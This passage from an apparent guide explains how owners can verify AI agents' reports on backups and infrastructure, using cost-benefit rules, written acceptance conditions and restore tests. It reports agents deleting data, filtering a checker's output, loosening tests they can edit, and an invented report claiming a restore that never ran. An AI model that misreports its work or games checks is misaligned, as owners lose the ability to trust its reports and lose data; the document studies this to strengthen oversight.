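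Okumura's experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether readers would have followed the advice. It also tested claims about cause and effect, not reports of finished work. But those reports are also written for practical use, so the result is a reason not to take a lack of caveats as a sign that there was no doubt.

The same experiment suggests that agents have an advantage over older automation, because people can question them. Okumura followed the practical answers with one sentence asking the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, and 71% to 100% of the new answers included the missing caution. Unlike the Royal Majesty's officers, who couldn't ask their autopilot how it knew where the ship was, an owner can ask an agent to list the files in the backup storage with their sizes and dates, and at GitLab that list would have been empty.

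This helps only if the question leads to new evidence. An agent that answers "are you sure?" by rereading its own script is like the ship's alarm, which compared two estimates made from the same readings. Even a list of files can mislead if the agent looks in the wrong storage account, so an owner with a lot at stake has reason to check the storage herself.

Finally, an agent's tasks vary far more than an autopilot's. The Royal Majesty's GPS did one job for years, so its record was at least relevant to the next voyage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of AI systems as "jagged", meaning that a system can do well at some hard tasks and fail at others that seem simpler. Twenty good scripts from an agent are therefore only limited evidence that it will handle its first database migration well.

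### What carries over to agents

Some of the older findings have a counterpart in research on AI agents, but few of the newer studies repeat the original experiments closely.

| Older finding | Closest evidence with AI agents | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| People accept wrong output when better evidence is at hand | Participants left most of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* unrepaired | Partly repeated, but without a comparison group that worked alone |
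| Monitoring weakens when an automated system has a steady record | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on | Similar decline, but in approvals, not in checks of finished work |
| Experience doesn't remove the problem | Frequent users of agents caught no more silent defects than others | Consistent, from one small experiment |
| A visible failure restores only some of the lost attention | In *Looks Fine to Me*, detection seemed to drop again after a single correct task | Suggestive only |
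| Constant reliability causes more complacency than changing reliability | No direct counterpart in these experiments | Assumed |
| Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention | Interviews about being rushed | Assumed |
| A second person doesn't reduce errors | No direct counterpart in these experiments | Assumed |

An agent's reliability probably varies because its tasks do, but that may not keep its owner alert. Changing reliability kept people alert in the flight simulation, where participants could see the gauges and so could notice when the program began missing more faults. An owner whose backups fail silently gets no such signal, so an agent whose reliability varies may look to her like one that never fails.

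It is also uncertain whether the finding about adding a second person applies to reviews of an agent's work. Skitka's crews watched the same instruments at the same time, whereas a colleague reviewing an agent's work can log in to the server separately and try to restore a file. The finding probably does apply if the colleague only reads the agent's report. Examining the system seems more likely to help, but the crew experiments didn't test that.

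## Deciding before the work starts what will be checked and by whom

A completion report makes the job feel finished, so its arrival is a bad time to decide how much checking the work needs. An owner who reads that a test run succeeded may settle for whatever the agent tested. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pre-commitment, in which people record their own view before they see the AI's, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. For infrastructure work, this means deciding before the agent starts which results to check, what counts as a pass and who will judge whether the work has passed.

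### When a check is worth its cost

On average, a check pays for itself when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*

This is the earlier calculation for the shop's restore test, where *q* is the chance that the report is seriously wrong, *s* is the chance that the check reveals the fault, *L* is the loss avoided by finding the fault now, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose an agent is going to back up a production database, and there is a 5% chance that its report will be wrong. An undetected fault would cost the business $20,000, and a $50 check would reveal 80% of faults. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000, or $800, so the owner should make it. For a disposable test server where a fault would cost only $100, the same check is worth $4, so the owner should skip it.

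These figures are assumptions, and *q* is especially hard to estimate because researchers have measured so little real backup work. But the decision often doesn't depend on the exact number. The $50 check on the production backup breaks even when 0.31% of reports are wrong, so it would still be worth making if the assumed 5% were 16 times too high.

*L* is easy to misjudge because it includes only the loss an early check would prevent, not all the damage a fault could do. If customers would report a broken web server within the hour, an early check saves at most an hour's trade, but an early check on a backup can save the whole $20,000. This assumes she can act if the check finds a fault, for example by keeping her old copies while someone repairs the new ones.

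The rule also helps her decide when to stop checking. Once the production backup passes its first check, the chance that it still has a fault falls from 5% to about 1%. A different check that would find half of the remaining faults is worth about $104, so spending $50 on it still makes sense. Repeating the first check is worth almost nothing, because it would probably miss the same faults.

For the test server, the rule excludes only the $50 check. A quick $2 look is worthwhile if it would catch more than 40% of faults.

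The rule uses averages, so a 4% chance of saving $20,000 counts as $800. A business that couldn't survive a $20,000 loss has good reason to pay for more checking than the rule justifies.

### What a clean record proves

After a run of correct reports, an owner may want to lower *q*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) solves the same problem for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

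If a fraction *r* of an agent's reports are wrong, the chance of getting *n* correct reports in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Checked reports, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Twenty correct reports are therefore compatible with an agent that is wrong one time in seven. That figure is an upper bound, and the true error rate may be far lower. But lowering the bound to 0.31%, where the $50 backup check stops paying for itself, would take about 960 correct reports in a row, and few small businesses will ever have that many. A single error among the first 20 would raise the bound to about 22%.

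A clean record also depends on how hard someone looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials that report no harm to ask how thorough the detection methods were. Reports that the owner accepted without checking don't count towards her 20 clean results. If her checks would reveal only 80% of faults, the bound after 20 clean results rises to 17.4%. If none of her checks could have revealed a misplaced backup key, the record is no evidence about misplaced keys.

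The formula assumes that the reports are independent and equally likely to be wrong. Infrastructure work often breaks both assumptions. If an agent sets up 20 servers with one script, a mistake in the script affects all of them, so the 20 reports are closer to one independent trial than to 20.

The second assumption doesn't hold for a new kind of task or a new model version. A new version may be better on average but still fail at something the old one did well. The old record is still some evidence, but the bound no longer applies, so the owner should start a new count for each model version and each kind of task.

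### When the person checking doesn't bear the loss

The shop owner bears both the burden of checking and any losses, but in a company, an employee often does the checking while the employer bears most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation mathematically.

In the model, a worker chooses how much of a task to delegate to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. More checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, which takes as much work as usual and has the usual chance of success. Workers know how reliable the AI is and choose what suits them best. The employer has more at stake in the outcome than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

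Workers differ in how much effort they need to do the task by hand and in how many errors they catch for a given amount of checking. People who are poor at checking must spend more effort to find the same error.

When the worker delegates the whole task, the value of checking is

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the check reveals it) × (value of redoing the task) − (cost of the check)

The value of redoing the task has the same form as *q* × *s* × *L* − *c*. It is the worker's gain from success, multiplied by the chance of succeeding by hand, minus the extra work. Checking is therefore worth less to someone who couldn't fix the fault.

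The main result is that workers end up doing one of three things: working by hand, delegating with a check, or delegating without one. A small difference in ability can be enough to tip a worker from one to another. In the model's illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Putting three kinds of worker into that example gives these results:

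| Worker | Best choice for the worker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast by hand, poor at checking | Work by hand | 75% |
| Slow by hand, poor at checking | Delegate without checking | 65% |
| Slow by hand, good at checking | Delegate and check | 80% |

The two slow workers use the same AI and would do equally well by hand, but one is better at checking the AI's work. Delegating is a sensible choice for each of them, but the employer gains when the good checker delegates and loses when the poor checker does.

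Better AI can make the employer's results worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the fast worker who is poor at checking does best by delegating without a check, and that worker's success rate falls from 75% to 70%. If the AI's true rate is 65% but the worker believes it is 70%, the worker makes the same choice and the success rate falls to 65%.

Only the worker with the mistaken belief trusts the AI more than it deserves. The slow worker who is poor at checking already knows that the AI fails about a third of the time and still finds checking too expensive, so a warning about AI errors would not change that worker's decision. Suppose the company's $20,000 backup loss would cost an employee only $500 worth of trouble. With the earlier figures, the $50 check is worth $20 to the employee and $800 to the company.

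The company could make the check easier, assign it to someone who is good at it, or reward people for doing it. In the model, paying workers for visible checking effort leads more of them to delegate and check. In practice, people may work towards whatever the company measures, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues raise about monitoring reviewers. It is probably safer to reward workers for successfully restoring a database than for the time they spend inspecting it.

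The model shows that these effects can happen but doesn't measure how common they are. The sudden switches depend partly on assuming that the worker's benefit from delegating rises in proportion to the amount delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises more than proportionally, some workers delegate only part of the task and the change is more gradual, though the employer can still lose.

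They also fit the model to data from one clinician who read X-rays. Over 38 cases, the clinician was fully correct in 44.7% when working alone and 39.5% with help from an AI that scored 36.8% by itself. They present this analysis as a demonstration of how to use the model, not a test of it. They left out the few cases in which the clinician overruled the AI when it was correct, because the model assumes that people never reject good work.

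### Writing down what "done" means

OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to Codex, suggests that each request include a "Done when" line stating what must be true before the task is complete. The line should describe a result that a person can observe, such as "Someone without access to the old server can rebuild yesterday's orders from the stored copy." "Backups work" is too vague to check. The line should not describe only a method, such as "run this script every night", because an agent can follow a method exactly without producing anything useful.

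The agent should supply evidence for each claim. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for Claude Code recommends asking for the command the agent ran and what it returned instead of an assertion of success. The request should also let the agent write "not checked" next to a condition, so the owner knows where to look. If the agent has to report success for every item, it may guess about the ones it didn't check.

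The owner should keep the final acceptance check somewhere the agent can't write, and run it from an account the agent doesn't use. If the agent can edit the acceptance script or the list of expected results, it may loosen the test while trying to make it pass, even with no intention to deceive. The agent can still have its own tests to work with.

Someone also has to be responsible for accepting the work, or it may go unchecked, like GitLab's backups, which nobody was assigned to test. That person needs access to the system, enough knowledge to recognise a bad result and the authority to refuse it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from approval. A sole owner can't arrange that, but if she writes the conditions before the work begins, it is harder for her to lower the standard later just because she wants the job to be over.

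Some checks, such as looking for the first 02:00 backup, have to wait until the agent has finished. Each of these needs a date in someone's calendar, and the job is only provisionally done until they are all complete.

### The backup request, rewritten

The shop owner's original request was "set up nightly database backups". A better version might read:

> Back up the shop's order database every night, so I can recover my orders on a new machine if I lose this server and everything on it. Keep each copy for 30 days. Don't delete or change my existing copies. The table lists the conditions for "done". For each one, give me the command you ran, its output and the time. If you couldn't check something, write "not checked". I will decide whether to accept the work after my own checks.

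| Condition | Evidence from the agent | Owner's check and date |
|---|---|---|
| A complete copy reaches the online storage each night by 03:00 | Name, size and time of the test copy | Look in the storage herself the next morning and a week later |
| The copy opens without anything stored on the shop's server | Where the key is and how to use it | Recover the orders on another computer by Friday, using her own copy of the key |
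| The recovered data includes all orders up to the time of the backup | Number of orders and the latest order number when the copy began | Compare these with the shop's own sales records on Friday |
| She receives a warning if no new copy arrives by 04:00 | Result of a deliberately triggered warning | Confirm that it reached her inbox that day |
| Copies older than 30 days disappear, but newer ones remain | The storage rule that the agent set | Look at the list of copies after 35 days |

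The second condition would expose the misplaced key. The fourth would have caught GitLab's rejected warning emails, because it requires a message to arrive, not just email alerts to be turned on.

If the owner doesn't know what conditions to set, the agent can help write them. She could describe the loss she fears and ask which facts would show that the backups protect her against it. She should decide for herself which conditions matter before the work begins. She can test the list by imagining that her server has burned down with every condition met, and if she still couldn't recover her orders, the list is missing a condition.

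A disposable test server doesn't need a table like this. "Done when I can log in and the test page loads" is enough, because she will find out whether both work as soon as she uses the server.

### What the developers' guides recommend

Both companies' guides tell users to do more than read the closing message. OpenAI tells them to have Codex run the relevant checks and confirm that the final behaviour matches the request, and to review the work themselves before accepting it. It also suggests recording "what done means and how to verify work" in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex reads automatically, so that users don't have to remember the conditions for every job.

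Anthropic explains that Claude stops when the work looks done unless it has a check it can run. Its guide lists several ways to enforce a check, from a sentence in the request to a script that blocks the agent from finishing until the check passes. But Claude Code overrides the script and ends the turn after eight blocks in a row. A finished session therefore doesn't prove that the check passed, and the owner still has to look at the check's last result.

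The guides also share a weakness when applied to infrastructure work. Their examples come mainly from programming, where tests, builds and code comparisons usually produce a result within minutes. An agent that keeps working until a test passes will produce work that fits the test, which is useful only if the test covers the purpose of the job. A backup test on the shop's own server would not cover that purpose.

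Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that industry guidance tells users to review and double-check but gives them almost no means of doing it well. They cite Amazon Web Services, whose guidance describes roles for human reviewers but not how long periods of reviewing affect their attention. The complaint seems too strong for Anthropic's guide, which does provide working mechanisms. But most of these help the agent check itself, and the owner still has to arrange her own examination of the system.

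The guides don't ask users to watch everything. OpenAI lists supervising Codex step by step as a common mistake, along with scheduling a recurring task before it works reliably by hand. Someone who will run acceptance checks on the result has less need to watch each command.

### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Delegating work to an agent is sometimes pointless if a person has to check everything it does. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agents' code harder to read than their own, and a full review of a complicated change can take longer than making it. When checking would take more time than delegation saves and the stakes are too high to skip it, it is better to do the work by hand, as the fast worker does in the model.

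Infrastructure work is often easier to check because the owner can test the result without reviewing how the agent produced it. Recovering the orders and comparing them with her sales records takes about the same time whether the backup script has ten lines or a thousand.

Suppose setting up the production backups by hand would take her six hours, while writing the request takes half an hour and the check takes one hour. Delegating the work and checking it saves four and a half hours. Skipping the check would save one more hour, but on the earlier assumptions it would add an expected loss of $800. If she values her time at $50 an hour, that loss is equivalent to 16 hours of her time.

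Automating a repeated check can also make it cheaper. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* recommends writing down any rule that people keep enforcing by hand, so that the agent can apply it every time. Its example is a rule that rejects database migrations that delete a column without first preserving its data. If a check costs $50 by hand, and automating it costs $200 plus $2 per run, automation is cheaper from the fifth use onwards. However, a saved check can go out of date, so its owner has to review it when the system changes.

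Reading the agent's evidence also saves time. Anthropic points out that it is faster than rerunning the check and works for sessions nobody watched. For low-stakes jobs, it may be the only check worth doing. But the agent chooses which evidence to show, and in one session that Yang and colleagues studied, the agent had filtered a code checker's output down to lines that couldn't reveal an error. For the production backup, the owner can use the agent's evidence to find problems early and still do the Friday check herself.

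## Checking finished infrastructure and backup work

Once the owner has written down what "done" means, somebody still has to log in and check the work. *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* is a developer's account of doing this. An agent had tidied a folder of notes, and its report gave convincing reasons for deleting 474 files. The developer counted the deletions in the record of the change, opened four files that the agent had kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. These checks found no discrepancies.

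The developer chose these checks by asking how anyone would find out if the summary were subtly wrong. For work on servers, checking this usually takes five steps: confirming the target, reading the system state, using what was set up, causing a harmless failure, and looking again after the first unattended run.

### The acceptance check, step by step

The owner first confirms that she is looking at the right account, region, host (the particular machine) and environment (production or a test copy). On a Linux server, `hostname` prints the machine's name. At AWS, `aws sts get-caller-identity` prints the account number and the identity she is using. She compares these with her own notes rather than the agent's report, because an agent that set up the wrong server may name that server in its report. AWS's console lists databases one region at a time, so an empty list may only mean that she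 has selected Ireland and the database is in Frankfurt.

This check takes about a minute and does not test the quality of the work, but without it, every later check could pass on the staging copy while production has no backups.

Next she reads the system state directly, preferably through a read-only account so that a mistyped command can't break anything. If she asks an agent to collect the evidence, read-only access also prevents it from fixing a fault without her knowing there was one. She should check the settings in force, not only the file that describes them, since a program may still be running with the settings it loaded last week.

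Reading the state shows whether something is missing, misnamed or in the wrong place, but not whether the parts work together. Checking a small sample can also easily miss less common errors. If 5% of the developer's spreadsheet rows had been wrong, a random sample of eight would have missed them all about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

She should also work from her own list of conditions instead of checking each claim in the report. On the same night, the developer had eight agents converting eight collections of files, and all eight accurately reported success. None had updated the project's shared tracking document, because each avoided it in case another agent was editing it. Checking every claim in their reports would not have revealed this, because none was about the document.

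Then she uses the system as its users will, from where they will be. For a web shop, she places an order from a phone outside the shop's network. This finds faults in the connections between parts that each look fine separately. But it tests only one route at one moment, with her own permissions and settings. The usual Linux scheduler, cron, starts jobs with far fewer settings than a logged-in person has, so a script that works when she runs it may fail when cron runs it at 02:00 because it can't find a program it needs.

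She has to cause such a failure to find out whether anyone would be warned about it. She can copy the backup script, point the copy at a storage folder that doesn't exist, schedule it to run in a few minutes, and see whether a warning reaches her inbox. The test should never touch real data, and she should know how to undo it before she starts. If a warning arrives, it shows only that this kind of failure triggers one. For example, if the script itself sends the warning, she won't get one when the script fails to start.

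The last step has to wait until the job has run unattended, which is when expired logins and missing permissions tend to appear. She looks for output from that run and checks its time, because a server set to UTC will start a 02:00 job at 04:00 in Berlin in summer. Some settings last only until the server restarts, so a planned restart is worth including if the business can tolerate one. One successful night can't reveal faults that take weeks to develop, such as a disk that slowly fills up.

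If a step fails and the agent repairs the fault, the repair is new work with a new completion report. The person checking the work should repeat every check whose result the repair could have changed, not just the one that failed.

### Five common jobs

| Job | Usual weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | The schedule contains an entry, and a run by hand returned exit code 0 | Fresh output with the right contents, from a run that nobody started |
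| Monitoring alert | The alert is switched on, and the "send test message" button works | A real reading crosses the limit, and the message reaches the right person |
| Firewall rule | The rule is in the configuration file, and the command returned 0 | A permitted address can connect while a forbidden one can't |
| Certificate renewal | A new certificate file exists, and the renewal command returned 0 | A browser outside the network receives the new expiry date |
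| Database migration | The migration tool returned 0, and the database has the new version number | Counts and totals match the old database, the indexes exist, and the program can read and write |

If the schedule has no entry or the command returned an error, the owner knows that the job isn't done, but a schedule entry and a command that ran without errors don't establish that it is.

A test-message button checks delivery but not the condition that should trigger the alert. If the agent attached a disk-space alert to the wrong disk, the test message will still arrive. If the alert should fire at 90% and the disk is half full, the owner can test the actual rule by lowering the limit to 40% for a few minutes. The owner then has to set it back to 90% and confirm that the warning clears.

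A firewall test needs both a connection that should work and one that should be blocked. If the test tries only the forbidden connection and it fails, the service might be down for customers too. Both attempts must come from outside the server, because a server's connections to itself usually bypass the rules for outside traffic. Many servers have both IPv4 and IPv6 internet addresses, and a rule for one doesn't necessarily cover the other.

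Browsers use a site's certificate to confirm that they have reached the real site, and each certificate expires after a set period. A web server typically reads its certificate when it starts or reloads its settings, so a renewal can put a valid new file on the disk while visitors still receive the old certificate. When the old one expires, their browsers display a warning. Viewing the certificate in a browser shows which one the server is sending, but not whether the next renewal will work without help, so the owner needs a reminder to check again when that renewal is due.

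For a migration, the owner should compare the old and new databases while nobody can add records to either, or new orders will make the counts differ. The counts can match even if some values have changed. If the migration made every order's timestamp two hours later, the number of orders would stay the same, but some orders from the last evening of each month would move into the next, so comparing monthly totals would probably expose the error. The owner should check for missing indexes separately, since neither counts nor totals would reveal them.

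### The Swedish television season

Backups need a longer check than any of these jobs because nobody uses them until the original is gone. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The raw footage survived, but the production company, Mastiff, has to edit the whole season again.

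The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. The newspaper put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

TV4 disputes that an AI agent caused the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first denied only that an agent had acted independently. After an investigation, TV4 attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. Lindqvist's denial left open the possibility that a person had made a mistake while using an AI tool, but TV4's later explanation seems to exclude it. TV4 hasn't published its investigation and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so the cause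 is still unsettled.

Nobody disputes that the backup failed. KultureGeek's *The Challenge* quotes Lindqvist as calling this the big problem. A second, working copy would have preserved the edit whether an agent or a person deleted it, so on this point it hardly matters which account is right.

The public accounts don't explain how the backup failed. Mastiff may have had no backup of the edit, one it couldn't restore, or one that was lost in the same deletion. The footage survived, but most of the labour was in the edit, which at least shows why it matters to check what a backup covers. CISA's *Back Up Business Data*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends starting with an inventory and suggests that a simple spreadsheet is enough.

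### The backup ladder

Evidence for a backup can be arranged as a ladder, from the easiest thing to establish to the most useful:

| Rung | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Job configured | Read the schedule on the server | The job never starts |
| Job ran | Find last night's run in the log | It copied nothing |
| File present and recent | List the storage with dates | The file is empty or incomplete |
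| Plausible size | Compare it with earlier nights | The contents are unreadable or old |
| Stored out of reach | Try to delete a dummy file using the agent's credentials | The real copy won't open |
| Restored elsewhere | Rebuild the data in a separate place | Records are missing or out of date |
| Contents compared | Compare counts, totals, dates and a sample with the original | Recovery takes too long |
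| Recovery time measured | Time everything from the alarm to a working service | A later backup fails |

A completion report for a backup job often covers only the first three or four steps of verification. AWS's *Perform periodic recovery of the data to verify backup integrity and processes* lists common mistakes at both early and late steps, such as assuming that a backup exists and restoring one without querying any of its data.

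Checking a backup's size takes little effort once there are earlier copies to compare it with. If the last three files were 412, 414 and 415 MB and tonight's is 207 MB, the program copying the database probably stopped halfway. A normal size is much weaker evidence that the backup worked, because the job may have copied last month's export again or encrypted the file with a key that nobody has.

**Storage out of reach.** Grigorev's snapshots disappeared along with his database, so this rung tests whether one command or set of credentials can remove both the original and the backup. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2024, addresses criminals who delete backups before demanding a ransom. The same protections work against an agent's mistake, because an agent with the owner's credentials can reach whatever a thief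 with them could.

NCSC suggests several ways a backup service can protect against deletion. It can block all deletions until a preset date, delay them, or keep deleted copies recoverable for a time in a place that customers' accounts can't alter. It can also block destructive requests from every customer account, including those used by administrators and backup programs, and require approval through a separate channel. NCSC points out that delays and recoverable copies help only if the owner notices the deletion in time.

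It also recommends keeping backups for a fixed period instead of keeping a fixed number. Suppose the shop's storage keeps the latest seven copies. An agent trying to repair a broken backup script could run it seven times in an hour and replace a week of good backups with seven bad ones. A rule that keeps every copy for 30 days prevents this.

CISA recommends the widely used rule of keeping three copies on two types of storage, with one copy off-site. James L notes in *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 NCSC post, that this rule doesn't require any copy to be offline. An agent that can log in to all three places can therefore delete all three copies. For cloud storage, James L suggests letting the machine that makes backups create new files but not overwrite old ones, and refusing connections when no backup is due.

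To test whether the agent can destroy backups, the owner can put a worthless file in the backup storage, try to delete it with the agent's credentials, and check whether it is still there or can be recovered. She should never try this on a real backup. Grigorev enabled versioning on his storage, which keeps earlier versions of deleted files, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He acknowledges that someone can still turn off deletion protection from the command line, so it mainly prevents accidents.

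CISA's ransomware guidance recommends regular backup tests "in a disaster recovery scenario", which in practice means restoring somewhere else, as if the original server and everything on it were gone. AWS's *Restore testing* recommends using a separate account for scheduled tests. It also lists denied access to an encryption key among the common reasons for a failed restore, so the shop's misplaced key is a fairly ordinary fault. NCSC's remedy is to let customers keep a master key on paper in a safe.

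Which backup to restore depends on the loss she fears. The latest one protects against a dead disk. If somebody corrupts the orders and nobody notices for days, she will need an older copy, and CISA advises that a business be able to go back at least seven days. It also recommends practising partial restores as well as full ones, since someone who has lost one table won't want to overwrite the others. AWS's service can choose a random backup from a set period, which tests older copies too over time.

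**Comparing the contents.** One way to check a backup is to decrypt a random sample of files from the backup site and compare them with the same information at the main site. This example comes from the catalogue of security controls by NIST, the US standards institute, as reproduced in graphgrc's *NIST 800-53v5*. The catalogue calls for this kind of reliability test on moderate- and high-impact systems. For high-impact systems, it also calls for a test in which staff restore selected system functions from a sample of the backups, according to the copy published by Open Security Architecture.

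AWS suggests comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the contents do. The restored copy has to match the source as it was when the backup began, because a live database has usually changed by the time anyone restores a copy, and its checksum would then differ even if the backup were perfect.

Backup guidance uses two targets. The recovery point objective is how much recent data, measured in time, a business can tolerate losing. The recovery time objective is how long it can tolerate being without the service. If backups run nightly at 02:00, a disk failure at 01:55 loses almost 24 hours of orders, or almost 48 if the previous night's backup also failed. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* gives the example of a 15-minute recovery point objective, which requires a backup at least every 15 minutes.

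Google Cloud judges a restore test by both targets and by the integrity of the data. It also recommends testing the entire application with the restored data, because a healthy database is little use if the shop's website can't connect to it. The measured recovery time should therefore run until a customer could place an order, and include the time spent finding the key, logging in to the storage and locating the instructions. NCSC adds that a company should be able to reach its backup service even if all its own systems are down, which rules out keeping the only copy of the password on the server.

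Recovery is faster when the steps are written down, and AWS considers it a mistake to restore without written steps. A good way to test the steps is to have someone who didn't write them follow them.

### Grigorev's nightly restore test

Grigorev automated most of the more thorough backup checks after the DataTalks.Club database was deleted, as he describes in his newsletter, alexeyondata. AWS makes a regular backup at 02:00. At about 03:00, a small program builds a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then runs one query, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`, to count the rows in the `email` table. If the query succeeds, the system stops the new database and deletes the one it built the day before.

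Stopping the copy saves money because Grigorev then pays for storage but not for a running server. He could still start the database in an emergency, although its data could be a day out of date. A program builds this copy outside Terraform, so another mistaken destroy command probably wouldn't remove it.

The nightly test is much better than trusting a list of snapshots because it proves that AWS can turn the latest backup into a database that answers a query. The 20 to 30 minutes are only part of the recovery time, since he would still have to connect the course platform to the copy. He keeps separate backups in S3, Amazon's file storage, but doesn't describe a similar test for them.

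The count query is the weakest part, at least as he describes it, because he doesn't mention comparing the answer with an expected number. A count can succeed on very bad data. Suppose the shop's backup began at 02:00 on 6 October, when the live database held 48,210 orders worth $2,651,550. These invented results show what the owner might find in five different restored copies:

| Restored copy | Number of orders | Newest order | Total value |
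|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and current | 48,210 | 6 October 2026, 01:52 | $2,651,550 |
| Stopped halfway | 24,105 | 11 May 2024, 16:20 | $1,325,775 |
| A month old | 46,980 | 6 September 2026, 01:47 | $2,583,900 |
| Amounts missing | 48,210 | 6 October 2026, 01:52 | None |
| Empty table | 0 | None | None |

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders` runs without an error on all five copies, returning 0 for the empty table. A test that checks only whether the query worked would pass every copy, including four that the owner would find unacceptable after a disk failure.

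Comparing the count with the live figure catches the empty table and the half-finished copy. The month-old copy is harder, since it has 97% of the orders. An automatic test that allowed a 5% difference, to avoid false alarms on busy days, would accept it. The date of the newest order gives it away at once. The copy with missing amounts has the right count and the right date, so only the total exposes it. One query can collect all three figures:

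```sql
SELECT count(*), max(created_at), sum(total)
FROM orders
WHERE created_at < '2026-10-06 02:00';
```

The backup script can run this query on the live database just before it starts copying and save the results separately. The test then runs the query on the restored copy and compares the two sets of results. Running it on the live database later is less reliable, because a refund at 09:00 might change the total for orders placed before 02:00.

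If orders arrive or change between the query and the start of the backup, the figures may differ slightly even when the backup is good. The owner can pause orders briefly, or allow a difference of a few orders but not of 5%. The limit on the newest order's age should suit the business. A shop that sells around the clock might investigate a gap of three hours, while one that sells mostly at weekends would need to allow several days.

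These three figures cover only one table. A copy could contain every order but none of the customers' addresses, so the test should also count the rows in the other important tables. Two wrong amounts could also cancel out in the total. Comparing every field of 20 random orders with the originals would catch widespread errors of this kind, but probably not a single altered order.

Comparing the saved figures with the backup would also miss the mistake if the agent had connected the script to the staging database, because both would come from staging and would match. The owner should occasionally compare the restored orders with a record the script never touches, such as her payment company's list of sales.

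### When the check stops running

A nightly restore test is a scheduled job, so it can stop without anyone noticing, just like the backup it tests. Someone may remove its schedule during a cleanup, or its password may expire. If the owner is notified only when a test fails, hearing nothing might mean that every test passed or that none has run for months.

With AWS's restore testing service, a backup failure can go unnoticed in a subtler way. Each plan restores backups from a chosen period, and AWS leaves a database out of the test if it has no backup from that period. Suppose the plan restores the latest backup from the past seven days, and backups stop after 1 October. For the next week, the plan would keep restoring the 1 October copy successfully. After that, AWS would leave the database out, so the test would show no failed restore for it. Checking the date of the newest order in the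 restored copy would have revealed the problem on the second day.

The step that examines the data can also be empty. AWS doesn't examine the data unless the customer adds a check. The sample code in AWS's *Restore testing validation* has a note where the customer should write the real check, then records the result as "SUCCESSFUL". A person or agent who installed the code unchanged would get a successful validation after every completed restore, even though no data was examined. AWS advises customers to read this step's logs to make sure it ran properly.

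The remedy for a job that stops silently is an alert when its success message is missing. The job sends a short message each time it succeeds, and a separate service alerts the owner if the next message is late. The owner no longer has to anticipate every cause, because a deleted schedule, a dead server and an expired password all stop the messages.

If the restore test normally finishes by 03:40, a limit of 26 hours since the last success would allow for a slow night and still alert her before 06:00. Google Cloud recommends a similar alert when the gap between backups exceeds the recovery point objective, and NCSC lists backups stopping among the events that should trigger a warning.

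The arrangement depends on a few details. The job must send its message at the very end, and only if everything before it passed. On a Linux server, the scheduled line might be:

```
./backup && ./restore-test && ./send-success
```

Here `&&` means "continue only if the previous command returned 0". A message sent at the start would prove only that the job had begun. The restore test must also return an error when the figures don't match, or the success message will be sent anyway.

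The service that waits for the message should run with a different company, or at least on a different server. Otherwise the failure that stops the backup could stop the alert too. Similarly, NCSC recommends delivering alerts in a way that works even when an attacker has compromised the customer's own systems. For a small organisation, it suggests an automated email to a shared mailbox that people monitor.

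Missing-signal alerts cause false alarms, for example when the owner has paused the job during repairs. If this happens often, people will start ignoring the alerts. Pausing the alert for a stated period is better than switching it off, because an alert that someone switches off may still be off months later.

A second service that watches the alert service could also stop, so at some point a person has to check. Every few months, the owner can hold back one success message and see whether the alert arrives. Between those tests, a weekly email giving the date of the newest order in the latest restored copy would show her how much she could recover.

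## Using software or a second agent to check the first

Someone who delegates many jobs can't inspect every server after each one, so they may want to have a program or another AI model do the checking. How much this helps depends largely on what evidence the checker has.

### One false report, four checkers

Suppose the shop's agent finishes its work on the backups with this invented message:

> Nightly backups now run at 02:00. The first copy contains the complete order database. I restored it to confirm that you can recover your orders.

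The agent never ran a restore. The script returned 0, but the copy holds only half the orders. The only encryption key is again on the shop's server.

| Checker | Evidence it sees | No restore was run | Half the orders are missing | The only key is on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reviewing itself | Its transcript, and the system if it runs new commands | Likely caught if it rereads the transcript | Caught only if it counts the orders | Caught only if it considers losing the server |
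| A second model reading the report | The message above | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A second model reading the transcript | Every recorded command and result | Caught | Can call the claim unproven, but not false | Possibly caught, since the transcript shows where the agent saved the key |
| A fixed script reading system state | The live database and the stored copy | Missed, but the script runs its own restore | Caught | Caught only if the script runs on another machine |

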